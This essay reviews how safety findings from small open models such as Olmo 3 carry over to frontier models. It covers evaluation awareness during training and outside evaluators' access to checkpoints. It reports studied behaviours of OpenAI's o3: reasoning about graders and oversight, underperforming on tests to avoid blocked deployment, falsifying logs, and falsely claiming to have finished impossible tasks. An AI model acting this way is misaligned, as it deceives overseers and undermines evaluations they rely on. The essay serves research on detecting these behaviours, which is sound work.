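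Some effects barely appear in the smaller model. Minder and colleagues ran their experiment with first-person reflections on a 1.7B model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3B model trained on 500 billion. Adding the reflections from the start, instead of only in midtraining, improved results on the moral dilemmas by about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger. The advantage over the ordinary model grew from about 2 points to 18. If they had tested only the 1.7B model, they might well have concluded that the timing made little difference on the dilemmas.

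Other effects in the same study hardly changed with scale. The advantage of early reflections stayed about the same on the full constitution test, although it doubled from 7 to 14 points on the hard questions. Midtraining alone worked about as well as early reflections against jailbreaks at both scales. Minder and colleagues infer that small experiments may underestimate the benefits on harder and less familiar tests. This is plausible, but they tested only two scales, which differ in both model size and amount of data, and ran each version essentially once.

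Their result also casts doubt on some of their ablations. They tested which features of the reflections mattered by trying variants such as third-person comments and reflections placed at the end of a document. But they ran these tests only at 1.7B, where the effect on the dilemmas had barely appeared, so a feature that seemed unimportant for the dilemmas could still matter at 3B.

Baines and colleagues found that midtraining on documents about the charter or the profit motive changed the choices of their 12B, 27B and 110B models, but not those of Gemma 3 4B at any dose they tried. They left the 4B model out of their main comparisons. It received at most 50 million tokens of midtraining and the larger models up to a billion, so the dose may explain part of the difference. The benefit also varied among the larger models. On the two charter rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate, charter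 midtraining raised accuracy by 11 points in Gemma 3 27B and by 34 in the 110B GLM-4.5-Air. Those two models come from different developers, so size is only one possible reason for the gap.

The midtrained preference was more consistently fragile. In all three larger models, the fine-tuning examples influenced the choices more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did. In *Echo Chamber*, by contrast, reinforcement learning moved the 150M and 1B models toward different answer formats.

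### Behaviors and training that small open models lack

Scale also limits which behaviors researchers can test. Small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely about a dilemma, so Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared options. They write that more capable models would allow tests of strategic deception, reward hacking and harmful actions by AI agents. To search its environment for the program that will grade it, for example, a model has to plan over many steps and use tools. If a 3B model never does this, it may lack the ability, so its developers can't infer that a larger model trained on the same data would behave well.

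Reinforcement learning is another large gap between open models and frontier models. Post-training of Olmo 3 32B Think took about a fifth as long as its base training, and the extra reinforcement learning for version 3.1 used about a tenth as many GPU-hours as training the base model. Minder and colleagues, whose own models had no reinforcement learning, cite reports that some companies already use about as much compute for it as for pretraining. In the main experiments of Baines and colleagues, general post-training used about 10 percent as many tokens as Olmo 3's and also included no reinforcement learning. They expect their methods may not match those of frontier companies, and call for companies to disclose more about their research. A tendency that develops slowly during reinforcement learning might be missing from all of these models but common in a frontier model.

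#### Shared training data

Agreement between several open models is also weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because their developers often use the same text. Most of the answers in Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data come from other developers' models. Minder and colleagues took their pretraining text from Olmo 3's corpus and used a Qwen model to write their reflections and SFT answers. Baines and colleagues mixed in Olmo 3's midtraining data and used its instruction data, and Tice and colleagues used mostly Olmo 3's data for post-training. If an unusual feature of the shared data affects all three studies, finding the same result in each doesn't rule out that feature as the cause.

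A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly such overlap reduces the evidence. If the results of $n$ lineages have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, then their average is as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent lineages. Liu and colleagues measured cooperation in seven lineages. If the correlation among them were 0.3, an invented figure, they would be worth only 2.5 independent ones, and the true uncertainty about the average effect would be about 1.7 times as large as a calculation that assumes independence would give.

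Training on another model's answers can also make the wrong stage look responsible for a behavior. Olmo 3's SFT data often mention tests because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the data, and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning also taught it to mention tests, then what looks like an effect of SFT in Olmo 3 originated in DeepSeek-R1's training. Researchers can't check this with any number of Olmo 3 checkpoints.

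### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3 and in OpenAI's o3

Evaluation awareness is the best available case for comparing open models with a frontier one, because researchers have followed it through training in both. In Olmo 3 32B, remarks about being tested were common after SFT, fell during DPO and rose again during RLVR. Bharadwaj and Kirk, who found this pattern, say they are unsure whether it would hold for frontier models, because developers train those models quite differently.

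Results from smaller models don't fully carry over to larger ones even within Olmo 3. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave each stage of the 7B and 32B models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and sampled three answers to each. A language model scored the answers from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of it). The table shows the percentage of answers that scored above 0.

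| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Think (after RLVR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

SFT raised the rate at both sizes. The last stage added 2.3 points at 32B and 0.7 at 7B, though the 7B increase is small enough to be chance. DPO lowered the rate at 7B but not at 32B, although Bharadwaj and Kirk saw a sharp fall at 32B with harmful requests. The effect credited to DPO therefore seems to depend on the prompts. The rates also call for caution because nearly all the post-trained answers that scored above 0 got a 1, which stands for weak or ambiguous signs.

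The models' internal activations changed more similarly at the two sizes. Heidari and colleagues looked for the direction in the activations that best separates prompts about talking to an evaluator from prompts about talking to a real user. At both sizes, this direction changed noticeably between the base model and SFT, then hardly at all. The cosine similarity between the directions at any two post-training stages was at least 0.998, where 1 means identical. But the direction barely predicted which answers would mention a test, so its stability can't be used to forecast what a larger model will write.

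#### What happened during o3's training

The frontier evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). Schoen, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, examined checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. This part of the training aimed to improve capabilities, came before any safety training, and included no alignment tasks. Over its course, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

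Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader behavior they call metagaming, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that aren't part of the model's scenario. Metagaming became more common on both kinds of test, and they report a similar rise in newer training runs. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test where the model has an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

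In another of their tests, the model learns that it is being evaluated on a set of questions. The two versions of the scenario differ only in whether scoring above or below a threshold blocks the model's deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation rose during training only when a high score blocked deployment, which gave the model a reason to underperform. A phrase that the model had merely picked up from its training text would probably have become more common in both versions.

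Reinforcement learning has an effect in the same direction in Olmo 3 32B and o3. This match is more persuasive than one between two open lineages would be, because the models come from different developers and probably share much less training data. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that thinking about the grader helps a model earn rewards, which would also lead us to expect the match. If so, they add, long reinforcement learning might produce metagaming in any sufficiently capable model.

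The size of the effect is much harder to compare, because the Olmo prompts were mostly harmful requests, the o3 tests put the model in situations where it might deceive someone, and the judges used different definitions. The rate in Olmo 3.1 rose about 1.5-fold on average during RLVR, while o3's rose tenfold.

The role of SFT is the part of the Olmo 3 result least likely to carry over to frontier models. The SFT answers that Olmo 3 learned to imitate mentioned tests 21 percent of the time on safety prompts, while o3 mentioned them in only 2 percent of alignment tests at the start of the period studied. A company whose SFT data rarely mention tests has little reason to expect SFT to make its model mention them much more often.

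Later training had mixed effects on o3, too. Between the end of this reinforcement learning and the released model, metagaming changed as follows:

| Test | Late in capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Underperforming to avoid consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Researchers would have concluded that alignment training nearly eliminated the habit if they had used only the first test, or that the later stages doubled it if they had used only the third. Even the first result is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on how to tell which happened.

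### Can outside evaluators examine frontier checkpoints?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could locate the rise in o3 because they had checkpoints from the middle of training, which OpenAI doesn't publish. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. One exception was GPT-5, for which OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints. Early checkpoints let testers start sooner, but finding the stage at which a behavior began requires checkpoints from before and after each stage.

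In September 2026, frontier companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive such access. If Anthropic's own researchers can load intermediate checkpoints, the METR team presumably can too.

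OpenAI's terms vary between evaluators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, another nonprofit that studies AI systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) contains the clearest commitment to looking inside training. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and assess models "throughout training", with scoped access. One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, which would be hard to answer without comparing a model at several points during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations capture behaviors such as deception.

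Some evaluators can study models during training, but it is unclear whether any can choose freely among saved checkpoints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged. That difference could matter for tracing a behavior, because an evaluator who can study only one stage can't tell whether the behavior was present earlier. Even a full set of checkpoints would allow only the stage comparisons researchers already make with Olmo 3. The company would have to run additional training to swap the data or the reward.

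The public may also see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, and it counts training details among the commercially sensitive facts it can't publish. A future report could therefore state that a behavior arose during reinforcement learning but omit what the company rewarded. Other developers would need that information to judge whether their own models are likely to develop the behavior.
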